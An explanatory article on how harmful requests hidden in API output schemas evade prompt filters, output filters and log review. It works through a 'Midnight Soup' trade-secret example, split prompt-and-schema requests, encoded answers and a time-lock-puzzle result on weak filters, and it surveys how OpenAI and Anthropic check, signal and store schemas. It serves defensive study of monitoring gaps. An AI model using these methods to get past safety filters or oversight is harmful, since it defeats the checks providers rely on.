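# Harmless prompts with harmful output constraints: why prompt filters and log review miss them, and what monitoring would have to read

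## How a request can carry instructions outside the prompt

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Companies that build software on these models use an application programming interface (API), through which their program sends a request to the model's provider, which returns an answer. Besides the message a person typed, the request can include an output constraint, a rule that limits the form of the answer. The most common kind is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields in an answer and the values each field may hold.

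Providers and their customers run automatic checks to catch harmful requests, and the simplest checks read only the messages. But a schema also contains words that shape the answer, so these checks miss a request whose harmful part is in the schema.

### The parts of a request

Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to that company's Claude models, lists the fields that a developer can set. For present purposes they fall into five groups:

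- The system prompt gives the model its role and standing instructions, for instance that it is a cookery assistant.
- The messages hold the conversation so far, both the user's side and the model's earlier answers.
- Tool definitions describe functions that the model may ask the developer's software to run, such as a stock price lookup. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs.
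- The output constraint fixes the form of the answer itself.
- Decoding settings control how the service picks tokens: how much randomness to allow, which strings should end the answer, how long it may run.

"The prompt" normally means the system prompt and the messages, which providers rank by authority. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response*, instructions from the system or developer take precedence over instructions from the user. This ranking applies only to messages. A schema is sent in a separate field and has no system, developer or user role, so the ranking doesn't specify how much authority its words have.

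Developers can also fix part of an answer from inside the messages by ending the conversation with an unfinished message in the model's name, which the model then continues. Anthropic gives the example of a multiple-choice question followed by "The best answer is (", which leaves the model to supply the letter. A prompt filter can check this text because it is in the messages, but the filter never receives the schema, which can dictate the opening of an answer just as firmly.

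Only the sender of the API request can set all these fields. Someone who types into a finished app normally controls one message, and the app's developer controls the rest. The risk therefore comes from people with direct API access and from users of any app that passes their schemas to the API.

### Why developers constrain the answer

Ordinary software cannot use an answer that is only nearly in the right format. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that a single missing brace can make the next program in the chain fail. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs*, schemas are meant to prevent malformed JSON (the text format that much web software uses to exchange data), missing fields and inconsistent data types, along with the error handling and retries that follow. OpenAI adds that developers no longer need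 strongly worded prompts to get consistent formatting.

In the providers' own examples, the schema contains much of the instruction. In one of OpenAI's samples, the system message is an instruction to extract "the event information", and the user's message mentions that Alice and Bob are going to a science fair on Friday. Only the schema specifies which facts to extract, with fields for a name, a date and a list of participants. In Anthropic's version, the message is a request for the key information in a sales email, and the schema defines "key" to include whether the sender wants a demonstration. A vague prompt with a specific schema is therefore normal, and a monitor that treated the pairing as suspicious would flag many honest developers.

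A schema can also hold a lot of text. The text can go in field names, lists of permitted values, fixed values that the answer must contain, patterns that a string must match, or field descriptions. OpenAI caps the names and values in one schema at a total of 120,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 English words, and descriptions do not count towards this cap.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

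A schema could work purely as advice, with the model reading it and doing its best. Services that guarantee the format go further and use constrained decoding, which means blocking every token that would break the rules. The service first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings count as valid. Then, for each token of the answer:

1. The model processes everything so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
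2. A separate program, the grammar engine, keeps track of how far the answer has got and works out which tokens may come next. The result is the mask.
3. The service sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The service rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, picks a token, appends it to the answer and starts again.

A token may come next if at least one valid complete answer begins with the text so far plus that token. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny grammar in which every answer is an opening brace, a list of pairs and a closing brace. At the first step, the mask blocks ordinary words, no matter how likely the model was to begin with one.

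Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, and Reddy and colleagues give the same formula in different letters. Write $h$ for everything so far (the request and the answer up to this point), $p(v \mid h)$ for the model's own probability of token $v$, and $A(h)$ for the set of tokens that the grammar allows. The probability after masking is

$$q(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v \mid h)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A(h)]}{\alpha(h)}, \qquad \alpha(h) = \sum_{w \in A(h)} p(w \mid h).$$

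The symbol $\mathbf{1}[v \in A(h)]$ equals 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 otherwise. The denominator $\alpha(h)$, which Reddy and colleagues call the feasible mass, is the total probability that the model assigned to allowed tokens before masking.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and has reached a field in its answer for the name of a soup. The middle columns show the model's raw scores and the resulting probabilities. Each probability is $e$ raised to the token's score, divided by the sum of $e$ raised to each of the four scores, which here is 31.19. The last two columns show the result of applying two different grammars.

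| Token | Score | Model's probability | Grammar allows "tomato" and "leek" | Grammar allows only "leek" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 3 | 0.644 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 2 | 0.237 | 0 | 0 |
| tomato | 1 | 0.087 | 0.731 | 0 |
| leek | 0 | 0.032 | 0.269 | 1 |

With two soups allowed, the feasible mass is 0.087 + 0.032 = 0.119, and dividing by it gives "tomato" about 73% and "leek" about 27%. The model's scores still affect which soup comes out, though its most likely token is no longer allowed. With only "leek" allowed, the feasible mass is 0.032, so the token with the lowest score in the table has a probability of 0.032 / 0.032 = 1 and comes out every time.

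That last column is forced text, meaning output the model had no choice about because the grammar allowed only one continuation. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) gives a simple measure of how much choice a grammar left, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step, summed over the whole answer. A choice between two soups contributes one bit, while a fixed string of any length contributes zero. Forced text is therefore evidence about whoever wrote the schema, and almost no evidence about the model.

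A forced token affects the tokens that come after it, because it becomes part of the history $h$ from which the model predicts them. A fixed value in the first field of a form therefore steers the free fields that follow, just as the opening words of a sentence steer the rest.

Researchers disagree about how much a format changes the content of an answer. Reddy and colleagues calculate the distortion at each step as the natural logarithm of $1/\alpha(h)$, which is 2.1 for the two-soup grammar above and 3.4 for the one-soup grammar. In their example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 inside a one-field form. It answered 27 when constrained from the first token, but gave the correct answer, 14, when it could first write a free draft. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and attributed most of the reported damage to differences in the prompts that earlier studies compared. They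 found that constrained decoding matched or beat free generation when the prompt and expected format were the same.

The two results can be reconciled because they compare different things. The algebra example keeps the question and the form the same and varies whether the model writes a free draft first, while the proof by Nguyen and colleagues holds any such reasoning fixed and compares only the final answers. They also assume that the grammar permits the correct answer, which matters more for safety. In the soup table, the most likely token was "Sorry". If the correct answer is a refusal and the grammar doesn't allow one, the assumption fails and the proof is no longer reassuring.

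Masking guarantees that a finished answer obeys the grammar, but it does not preserve the model's own relative probabilities for the valid answers. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that preserving them would require the service to weight each candidate token by the model's chance of going on to complete a valid answer from there, a step that the usual token-by-token mask does not include.

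Anthropic's service enforces a schema through the mask and also inserts a system prompt that explains the expected format, so the model can respond to words in the schema that the mask never enforces. Descriptions seem to be among these words, because changing only a description does not make the service recompile the grammar, which suggests that the grammar does not contain it. OpenAI advises developers to write clear titles and descriptions for important fields to get better answers, which would make little sense if the model never saw them. Anthropic also warns that even with the mask, a fixed value may come back with different capitalization, so a monitor that searches answers for forced text should ignore case.

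### Five places to look, and a secret soup

A monitor can examine a request and its answer at five points. A harmless example is the easiest way to show what is visible at each point.

A restaurant group runs a cooking assistant. Its model can access all the group's recipes and may share any except the one for Midnight Soup, which is a trade secret. Outside developers can send the assistant API requests. One developer sends a request whose only message is "Fill in the form." The request's schema describes a form with three fields. The first, for the dish, has the fixed value "Midnight Soup". The other two, for the ingredients and the method, accept any text. The schema forces the soup's name into the answer, and the model continues from there. If the model does not refuse, the developer gets the recipe.

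| Check | What it reads | What it would see here |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The messages and nothing else | "Fill in the form." No soup, no recipe |
| Schema filter | The output constraint on its own | The name of the soup, next to empty fields for ingredients and method |
| Joint filter | The prompt and the output constraint together | An instruction to fill in a form, and a form that asks for the secret recipe |
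| Output filter | The generated text, during or after generation | The name of the soup, followed by the recipe as it appears |
| Log review | Stored requests and answers, after the fact | Anything from the full exchange down to "Fill in the form.", depending on what the service stored |

Each filter can be a list of forbidden words or a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as permitted or not. People may also review the logs.

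The prompt filter may be good at recognizing harmful content, but it fails here because it never receives the output constraint that contains it. Training the filter on more examples of harmful prompts would not help, since an honest developer might send the same message with a harmless constraint.

The schema filter has the information it needs, but it could easily block harmless requests. The group's own menu software might send a form with "Midnight Soup" as the fixed dish and empty fields for the price and the allergens, and a filter that flags the name alone would block that form. To tell this form from the harmful one, the filter has to read the names of the empty fields and infer what a completed form would contain, which is harder than matching words.

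An output filter checks the recipe itself, which is what the restaurant group cares about, but it can miss the recipe if it reads only part of the answer. Suppose an engineer decides that forced text is uninformative, because the model did not choose it, and strips it out before the check. The filter would then receive a list of leeks, cream and spices with no name attached, and might well pass it as an ordinary soup. If the service streams the answer to the sender as the model generates it, a filter that waits for the end will also be too late, because the sender will already have the recipe.

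Log review comes too late to stop this request but could stop the sender's next one. A reviewer who saw the message and the answer but not the schema would naturally conclude that the model had malfunctioned, because it apparently disclosed a trade secret unprompted when asked to fill in a form. If the log also included the schema, the reviewer would see that the sender had named the soup there.

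### Three ways to arrange a request

The soup request pairs a harmless prompt with a harmful schema. Other arrangements are possible, and they put the evidence in different places.

A sender might ask outright for the Midnight Soup recipe in the message and attach an ordinary recipe card as the schema, with free fields for the dish, the ingredients and the method. The prompt filter then has everything it needs to judge the request, while the schema filter receives only a form that many cookery apps could have sent. The schema may still affect the outcome, because a recipe card has no obvious field for a refusal.

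A sender can also split a request between the prompt and the schema so that each part looks harmless alone and only the two together convey what the sender wants.

The last arrangement is the hardest to defend against. Separate prompt and schema filters could both work perfectly and still pass the request, so the prompt and schema have to be read together to judge it. A joint filter can do this before generation. An output filter may catch the problem later if the answer itself reveals it.

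### Where the idea comes from

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how output constraints can be used to get around safety measures. It began as a preprint in March 2025 and became a paper at the 33rd ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. The conference paper covers both harmless prompts sent with a harmful schema and divided requests. In the group's tests, a basic check of the grammar helped against the harmful schemas, but existing guardrails still missed most of the divided requests.

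Zhang and colleagues borrow two terms from computer networking, where the data plane carries traffic and the control plane sets the rules for where it goes. They assign the prompt to the data plane and the grammar that constrains decoding to the control plane. Prompt filters miss these requests because they check only the data plane, and the harmful instruction arrives through the control plane.

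Real services do not always separate the two planes so cleanly. Where a provider also writes the schema into a system prompt, as Anthropic does, the same words appear on both planes, and the model can recognise and refuse them like any other text it reads. A tool definition likewise combines prose for the model to read with a schema that the service can enforce. The two terms are more useful for identifying which channel a check covers than for classifying the contents of a request.

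Writers on attacks against language models often call a request "stealthy" when its wording is disguised or its answer looks innocent. Here the word has a narrower meaning: a request is stealthy to a particular monitor if the harmful part is absent from what that monitor reads, though the answer may be openly harmful. In the soup case, the answer is a complete recipe under the name of the dish, and anyone who read it would know at once what had happened. The request is still stealthy to the prompt filter, but not to the schema filter, because the schema contains the name of the soup. Whether it is stealthy to log review depends on whether the service kept the schema and the answer or only the messages.

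## Theory: what each monitor can and cannot tell apart

### Identical prompts

A short derivation shows exactly what a prompt filter loses by never receiving the output constraint. Write a request as a pair $(p, s)$, where $p$ is the prompt and $s$ is the output constraint. For each prompt, a prompt filter has some probability $m(p)$ of raising a flag. Because $s$ does not appear in $m(p)$,

$$P(\text{flag} \mid p, \text{harmful}) = m(p) = P(\text{flag} \mid p, \text{honest}).$$

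The left side is the detection rate for requests with this prompt, and the right side is the false positive rate. The two are equal for every possible prompt filter, which follows directly from the definition of a prompt filter.

Suppose that in one month 1,000,000 honest requests and 100 harmful ones share a prompt. A filter with no randomness would flag all of them or none, so suppose the provider instead flags a random 0.1% for review. On average it flags 1,000 honest requests and 0.1 harmful ones, and in about nine months out of ten it catches no harmful request. A flagged request has a 1 in 10,001 chance of being harmful, the same as a request picked at random from this traffic. Flagging half of the traffic would catch about 50 of the 100 harmful requests, but it would also flag about 500,000 honest ones.

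A better classifier doesn't help, because any change to $m(p)$ moves both rates together. A longer log of prompts doesn't help either, because it only adds copies of the same sentence. A log can help if it also records the sender's account or the constraint, but then the monitor has a new input and the equation no longer describes it.

In real traffic, some harmful senders will write prompts that honest developers would not. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a bound that covers this case. It concerns balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest requests that the monitor correctly passes, so that a coin toss scores 50%. For any monitor,

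$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the harmful and honest inputs differ as the monitor receives them. It is 0 if the two groups look identical and 1 if they never overlap. The inequality is an old result in statistics, and Xu adds a measurement of how far actual monitors fall short of it.

Suppose all the honest requests and 80 of the 100 harmful ones use the shared prompt, while the other 20 have prompts that no honest developer would write. TV is then 0.2, and the best possible prompt filter reaches 60% accuracy by flagging those 20 and passing everything else. A sender who has already put the harmful content in the schema loses nothing by copying an honest prompt, so the filter catches only careless senders, and the people it is meant to catch largely determine its maximum accuracy.

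Xu tested the lower end of the bound using language models as monitors. Each model read an exchange in which an assistant told a customer a personal detail belonging either to that customer or to another. Xu drew both details at random from the same pool, so nothing in the exchange showed whose detail it was. All nine models scored about 50%, and accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns.

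### Reading the prompt and the constraint together

The same derivation works for a schema filter, with $s$ in place of $p$. Neither filter is much use against a request that is harmful only when the prompt and schema are combined.

Suppose Midnight Soup is the dish the restaurant group serves at midnight on New Year's Eve. A waiters' app sends the message "Describe the dish we serve at midnight on New Year's Eve" with a form for allergens. A home-cooking app sends "Describe the tomato soup" with a form for ingredients and method. Both requests are legitimate. A sender who pairs the waiters' message with the form for ingredients and method is asking for the secret recipe, even though that message and that form each appear in legitimate traffic every day.

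Blocking a request whenever either of two separate filters flags it gains very little. If each half is as common in honest traffic as in harmful traffic, each filter's detection rate equals its false positive rate. The combined detection rate can't exceed the sum of the two filters' detection rates, so two filters that each flag 0.1% of honest requests will catch at most 0.2% of harmful ones.

A joint filter computes $m(p, s)$, so its input contains the harmful pairing and the forced equality disappears. The filter still has to predict what the model will output for that pairing. In the example, it must identify the dish the restaurants serve at midnight and predict that the model will identify it too and write the recipe into the form.

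Xu divides a monitor's errors into those that no monitor with the same input could avoid, those due to missing background knowledge, and those due to failing to use what it has. Adding the schema reduces only the unavoidable errors, and the rest can be large. When Xu made the clue obvious, for instance by giving a blood type as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100% and the nine models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. In a related test, six models were given the customer's true details. They averaged 68.2% without an instruction to compare the value against those details and 100% with one.

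These tests concerned leaked customer data, and none of the nine models is at today's frontier, so the percentages won't carry over to schemas. But the results suggest that, as well as pasting the schema into a guard model's input, an operator should ask the guard a specific question, such as what the completed form would contain. The guards that Zhang and colleagues tested on divided requests missed many of them even when they read both parts.

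### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A provider wants its filter to be small and fast because the filter runs on every request. The model behind the filter may therefore draw connections that the filter can't.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to abandon its safety rules. Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) argued in *Jailbreak Paradox*, a paper marked as work in progress, that a weaker model can never detect all jailbreaks of a stronger one. They translated three jailbreaks into Tamil, gave them to three models and had each model judge all nine answers. Llama-2, which knew almost no Tamil, judged none of them correctly, while GPT-4o got seven right. The proof is informal, and nine answers are a very small sample. Even if the claim is true, a weaker model might miss only one jailbreak in a million.

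Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that any filter much faster than the model will fail to distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but takes a fixed amount of computing to solve, even for someone with many computers. The proof's puzzle starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time. With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$, the ten squarings end at 16. Whoever set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. They multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, find that $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate $2^4 = 16$. With very large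 numbers, nobody knows how to find the factors in reasonable time, so everyone else has to do all $t$ squarings.

The sender encrypts a harmful request and hides the key in a puzzle. The encrypted text looks random, so the sender can use it in place of a language model's random choices when generating a prompt, and the result reads like an ordinary prompt. A specially built model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and answers the hidden request, but a fast filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. The special model behaves just like a normal one on nearly all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose it.

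How much this matters for deployed systems depends on the assumptions, and some of them fit much better than others.

The special model is the part of the result furthest from practice. The theorem proves only that such models exist, and doesn't show that any provider runs one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behavior may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. This precedent is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence of how often current filters fail.

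The speed gap is more realistic, since providers do use filters much smaller than the model. But the theorem requires a wide gap, so it would not cover a filter with half the model's computing time. A provider could also use a full-size model as the filter. Ball and colleagues object that the provider might then discard the untrusted model and use the filter instead, and that someone would still have to align the filter. This objection is strong if the provider distrusts its own model, but weaker if the model reliably refuses plain harmful requests and the provider only wants a copy of it to read the whole request first.

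The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems work this way, with separate guard models checking inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), however, combines external classifiers, trained from smaller models, with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added probes to production versions of its Gemini models. The theorem does not cover such monitors, which can use computation the model has already done.

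Finally, the innocent prompts have to vary in wording, because the hidden message replaces the random choices in that wording. The prompt "Fill in the form." has no room for a message, but a schema with thousands of words does. If the prompt and schema are treated as one long input, the theorem also applies to filters that read both.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions for a model that shares a secret key with malicious users or publishes a key for them. These results hold even for filters with more computing power than the model, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

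The soup request needs no cryptography or special model, and a provider can fix the problem by sending the schema to the filter. In the theorem, the filter already receives everything but lacks the time to decode it.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) put simple filters around a range of real models to look for a practical counterpart to the theorem. More filtering reduced the rate of harmful answers, but for every model the rate leveled off above zero. They identified harmful answers by keywords, and some of the filters also relied on keywords, so crude keyword matching may partly explain why the rate never reached zero.

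### Judging an answer by its meaning

An output filter can easily recognize the soup recipe, but theoretical difficulties arise when a filter has to classify an answer by its meaning or effect.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem shows that if a question about a program's behavior has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no general method can answer it correctly for every program. Language models can write programs, so no output filter can correctly classify every program a model might write as harmful or harmless.

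*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives an exact condition for the existence of a perfect filter, one that blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can decide whether a given answer breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not for a rule against programs that do something harmful when run, so every filter for the second rule will misjudge infinitely many answers.

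A filter that makes infinitely many errors may still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that passes nothing forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of permitted answers as one likes, though no single method can build it for every rule. Real services also cap the length of an answer, so the number of possible answers is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as an impossibly large lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues likewise accept that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, but they cite decades of work on virus detection as a sign that the problem is still hard in practice.

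An impossibility result about the worst case therefore doesn't show that ordinary harmful answers go undetected. High average accuracy isn't reassuring if the filter gets the important cases wrong. In the earlier example, a filter that passed everything would be right 99.99% of the time and miss all 100 harmful requests.

Output constraints can make the filter's task easier. If a schema allows only a short list of answers, the filter can check each one before the model generates anything. Adding even one free text field allows too many possible outputs to check this way.

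Another argument from Glukhov and colleagues does hold for answers of limited length. Suppose a sender asks the model to write its answer in a code that the sender can reverse. In the soup example, the request might include a list that swaps each ingredient for a different one, so the answer would look like a recipe for an ordinary stew. A filter that reads only the answer cannot rule out that a harmless-looking text is a harmful one in code, so it would have to block everything to guarantee that no harmful text gets through.

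The argument's weak point is that it requires the filter to be certain. Nearly every text that looks like a stew recipe is one, so a filter that works with probabilities can pass it. The argument also assumes that the model applies the code accurately. Models often failed to do this in 2023, but a model with a tool for running programs can do it. The code also has to reach the model somehow, and Glukhov and colleagues note that their strict result does not cover filters that read the input and the output together. The schema is part of the input, so if it contains the list of swaps, a filter that reads only the messages and the answer still lacks the key.

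Ball and colleagues also prove a result for output filters, this time allowing the filter more computing time than the model. For any model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. The result depends heavily on that standard, which counts an answer as harmful because of a puzzle hidden in its wording. The nearest real cases are answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that subtly shuts out certain customers. Ball and colleagues say output filters are trivial to construct when harm is easy to recognize in the answer. A trade secret in plain text is one such case.

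Sometimes no single answer is harmful, but a person can ask a series of acceptable questions and piece together something the provider meant to withhold. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies this case and proves that any defense which limits how much such a person can learn also makes the model less useful to honest users, who often need the same facts. How much usefulness is lost will vary from case to case. Log review has an advantage over the filters here, since a reviewer can compare many requests from the same account.

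The table shows which information each monitor has and the limit that follows. It assumes that each filter handles one request at a time.

| Monitor | Prompt | Output constraint | Answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Yes | No | No | For any prompt that honest users also send, its detection rate equals its false positive rate |
| Schema filter | No | Yes | No | The same equality holds for any constraint that honest users also send |
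| Joint filter | Yes | Yes | No | It has to predict what the model will write, usually with less computing power than the model |
| Output filter given only the answer | No | No | Yes | It can miss an answer in code, or one whose harm is hard to judge |
| Output filter given the whole request | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can read instructions for a code, but harm may still be hard to judge or spread over several answers |
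| Log review | If stored | If stored | If stored | It can compare requests, but only using what the service kept, and only after the answer has gone out |

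## Observation of deployed services: what is checked, stored and left out

How well a monitor can work depends on what it receives, but outsiders can't inspect the monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic. The main evidence is the documentation that the two companies publish for developers. It is good evidence of what they have promised customers but weaker evidence of what they check. A provider has good reason not to describe its filters to the people it hopes to catch, so it may check schemas without saying so.

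### Which constraints the services accept

Both companies accept schemas written in a subset of JSON Schema, a widely used standard for describing JSON data, and can apply them to the model's answer and to the inputs it writes for tool calls. Anthropic added the feature later. Its beta version required a header dated November 13, 2025, so Zhang and colleagues' remark that Anthropic had no such interface is out of date.

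Some of the restrictions happen to help a monitor. Both companies require every object in a schema to forbid extra fields, so the schema contains the name of every field that can appear in the answer. Anthropic also rejects references to schemas stored elsewhere on the web, so the request contains the whole constraint. It also rejects recursive schemas, in which a structure can contain copies of itself. OpenAI accepts these and uses one in a sample that builds web pages out of nested parts. A filter for OpenAI's service therefore can't always list every possible answer layout, though it can still list the field names.

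Field order matters to a monitor because a fixed value in the answer steers only the fields that come after it. OpenAI's service generates fields in schema order, while Anthropic's puts required fields first and optional ones after them. Suppose the Midnight Soup form lists the dish first but makes it optional, and requires the ingredients and the method. On Anthropic's service, the model would write the ingredients and the method before the forced name of the dish. The name would already be in the system prompt that Anthropic inserts, but a monitor that relied on schema order to reconstruct how the answer was written would get the sequence wrong.

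The services also limit the size of a schema. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields and 1,000 listed values. Anthropic caps the features that make a grammar slow to compile, such as optional fields (24 per request), and stops compiling any schema after 180 seconds. Anthropic gives compilation time as the reason for its limits. None of these limits is a safety check, and a short schema containing a harmful request would pass all of them.

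OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but, unlike a schema, doesn't fix the fields. A developer who wants particular fields has to describe them in the messages, so a prompt filter receives that description. The service also returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the context. OpenAI now recommends schemas over JSON mode wherever possible. This is good advice for reliability, but it moves the description of the form out of the prompt filter's input.

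### How a refusal gets past the schema

Both companies give their service another way to decline, so an output format with no room for a refusal is much less dangerous than it would otherwise be.

OpenAI returns a refusal in a separate field because a refusal may not follow the developer's schema. Software can check that field before it tries to read the structured output. With Anthropic, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema, and the response ends with the stop reason "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the response also includes a policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation.

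| Event | OpenAI's signal (Chat Completions) | Anthropic's signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses for safety reasons | Text in the refusal field | Stop reason "refusal", or ordinary text |
| A safety filter stops the answer partway | Finish reason "content_filter", perhaps with incomplete JSON | Stop reason "refusal", with a category and an explanation |
| The answer reaches its length limit | Finish reason "length" | Stop reason "max_tokens" |
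| The schema uses an unsupported feature | An error | An error (code 400) |

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent on the point summarized in the first row. In its guide to schemas, Anthropic says that any refusal made for safety reasons produces the stop reason. In its guide to refusals, it says that the stop reason appears only when a classifier interrupts the answer, and that the model's own refusals are returned as standard text. If this second description also holds when a schema is in force, the model might have to write its refusal in one of the schema's text fields. A recipe card, for example, could contain an apology under "method", with nothing in the response to mark it as a refusal. An operator who counts refusals would be wise to check the text as well as the stop reason.

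The signals are also easy to overlook. Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response (HTTP status 200), so a dashboard that tracks error rates won't show it. In a batch job, a refused request has the result "succeeded". Anthropic also encourages developers to set up a fallback that automatically retries a refused request on another Claude model, so the user never gets the refusal. This helps honest users whom a classifier has stopped by mistake, but if the operator records only the final answer, the record omits the refusal, which is the best sign that the request was unusual.

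A refusal can also come too late, because the sender of a streamed request has already received whatever the model wrote before the classifier stopped the output. In Anthropic's example, the response contains the fragment "Hello.." followed by the refusal details. In the soup example, the fragment might already list half the ingredients.

OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent content to do so. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. A reviewer who finds empty values in a log therefore can't tell from the answer alone whether the model refused the request or the input was unrelated to the schema.

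In Anthropic's service, the grammar does not apply to thinking, the reasoning that some Claude models write before the final answer. This gives the model one more opportunity to consider the request and object before the mask takes effect. Experiments are needed to show whether models use it.

### Whether anyone checks the schema

The documentation does not make clear whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety systems read schemas. OpenAI says that the model refuses for safety reasons and that the content filter stops a response when the output contains restricted content. Anthropic says its classifiers respond to content that violates its policies. Neither company specifies whether a schema counts as content.

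Anthropic's guide to schemas warns that if a field asks for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning, the request may lead to a refusal in a category called "reasoning_extraction". The wording of a schema can therefore lead to a refusal, at least for this subject.

The warning doesn't show which check produced it. A classifier might read the schema before generation starts, the model might react to the description of the form in the inserted system prompt, or an output filter might act once something like reasoning appears in the field. Only the first would be a separate monitor checking the schema. Timing would give a clue, since a refusal before any text suggests a check on the request, while one halfway through the field suggests a check on the output.

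Anthropic's service inserts the output format into a system prompt, which may help here too. If the input classifier reads the system prompt after this step, it receives at least some of the schema's words, even if nobody designed a filter for schemas. It would miss them if it read the request as the developer sent it and skipped the schema field. The documentation doesn't give the order of these steps, so an outsider would have to find out by testing.

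OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when a customer submits them, and keeps suspected images for manual review even for customers with the strictest privacy settings. It does not say in its data documentation whether it scans schemas or keeps them for review, and mentions them there only in connection with where data is stored.

### Schemas in storage

Compiling a schema into a grammar takes time, so Anthropic caches each compiled grammar for up to 24 hours after its last use, separately from message content. Each use restarts the 24-hour period, so a schema that an app sends every day can stay in the cache indefinitely.

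HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires special protection for information that identifies patients. Anthropic offers that protection for prompts and answers but not for cached schemas, which are stored separately. It therefore tells customers to keep patient information out of field names, lists of permitted values, fixed values and patterns. A clinic that wants a model to sort letters by patient could easily list its patients' names as the permitted values, which would put the names in a cache without that protection. Anthropic's list doesn't include field descriptions, which fits the earlier evidence that the compiled grammar doesn't contain them.

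OpenAI classes schemas as "system data", along with billing information, usage statistics and support requests. It defines system data as containing no customer content. Customers can choose the region where OpenAI stores their content, but that choice doesn't cover schemas, and OpenAI gives no retention period for them.

Both companies therefore treat a schema as a technical setting. That is accurate enough for most developers, since a form for calendar events contains nothing confidential, but it doesn't fit the soup request.

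The classification also makes it hard to tell what a log contains. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. These logs may contain customer content "such as prompts and responses", along with metadata derived from it, such as classifier results. Schemas aren't among these examples. The list isn't exhaustive, so the logs may include schemas, but an auditor shouldn't assume they do.

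### What zero data retention leaves for a reviewer

Many businesses don't want a provider to keep any of their data. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Once OpenAI approves a customer for this, it leaves the customer's content out of its abuse monitoring logs, and its main text services ignore any instruction in a request to store the response. A less strict option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps content out of the abuse logs but lets the customer keep using features that store data.

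Anthropic's arrangement has a wider exception for misuse. In a June 2026 version of *API and data retention*, Anthropic promises not to store customer data after returning the answer, except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. If it flags a session as violating its policies, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

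Suppose the developer who wants the soup recipe has zero data retention with Anthropic. After sending the answer, Anthropic keeps neither the message nor the recipe. It keeps a classifier result, which will look reassuring if the classifier read only "Fill in the form." For up to a day after the last use, it also keeps a cached form that names Midnight Soup. The form is the most informative part of the request, but Anthropic caches it to speed up later requests, and a form without the message, the answer or the sender's account would be of little use to an investigator.

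The exception for flagged sessions doesn't solve the problem, because it applies only if a prompt filter has already caught the request or an output filter has stopped the answer. Under zero data retention, a provider that builds a better joint filter can run it only on new requests. With a 30-day log that includes schemas, the provider could also run the filter on the past month's traffic and find the senders it missed.

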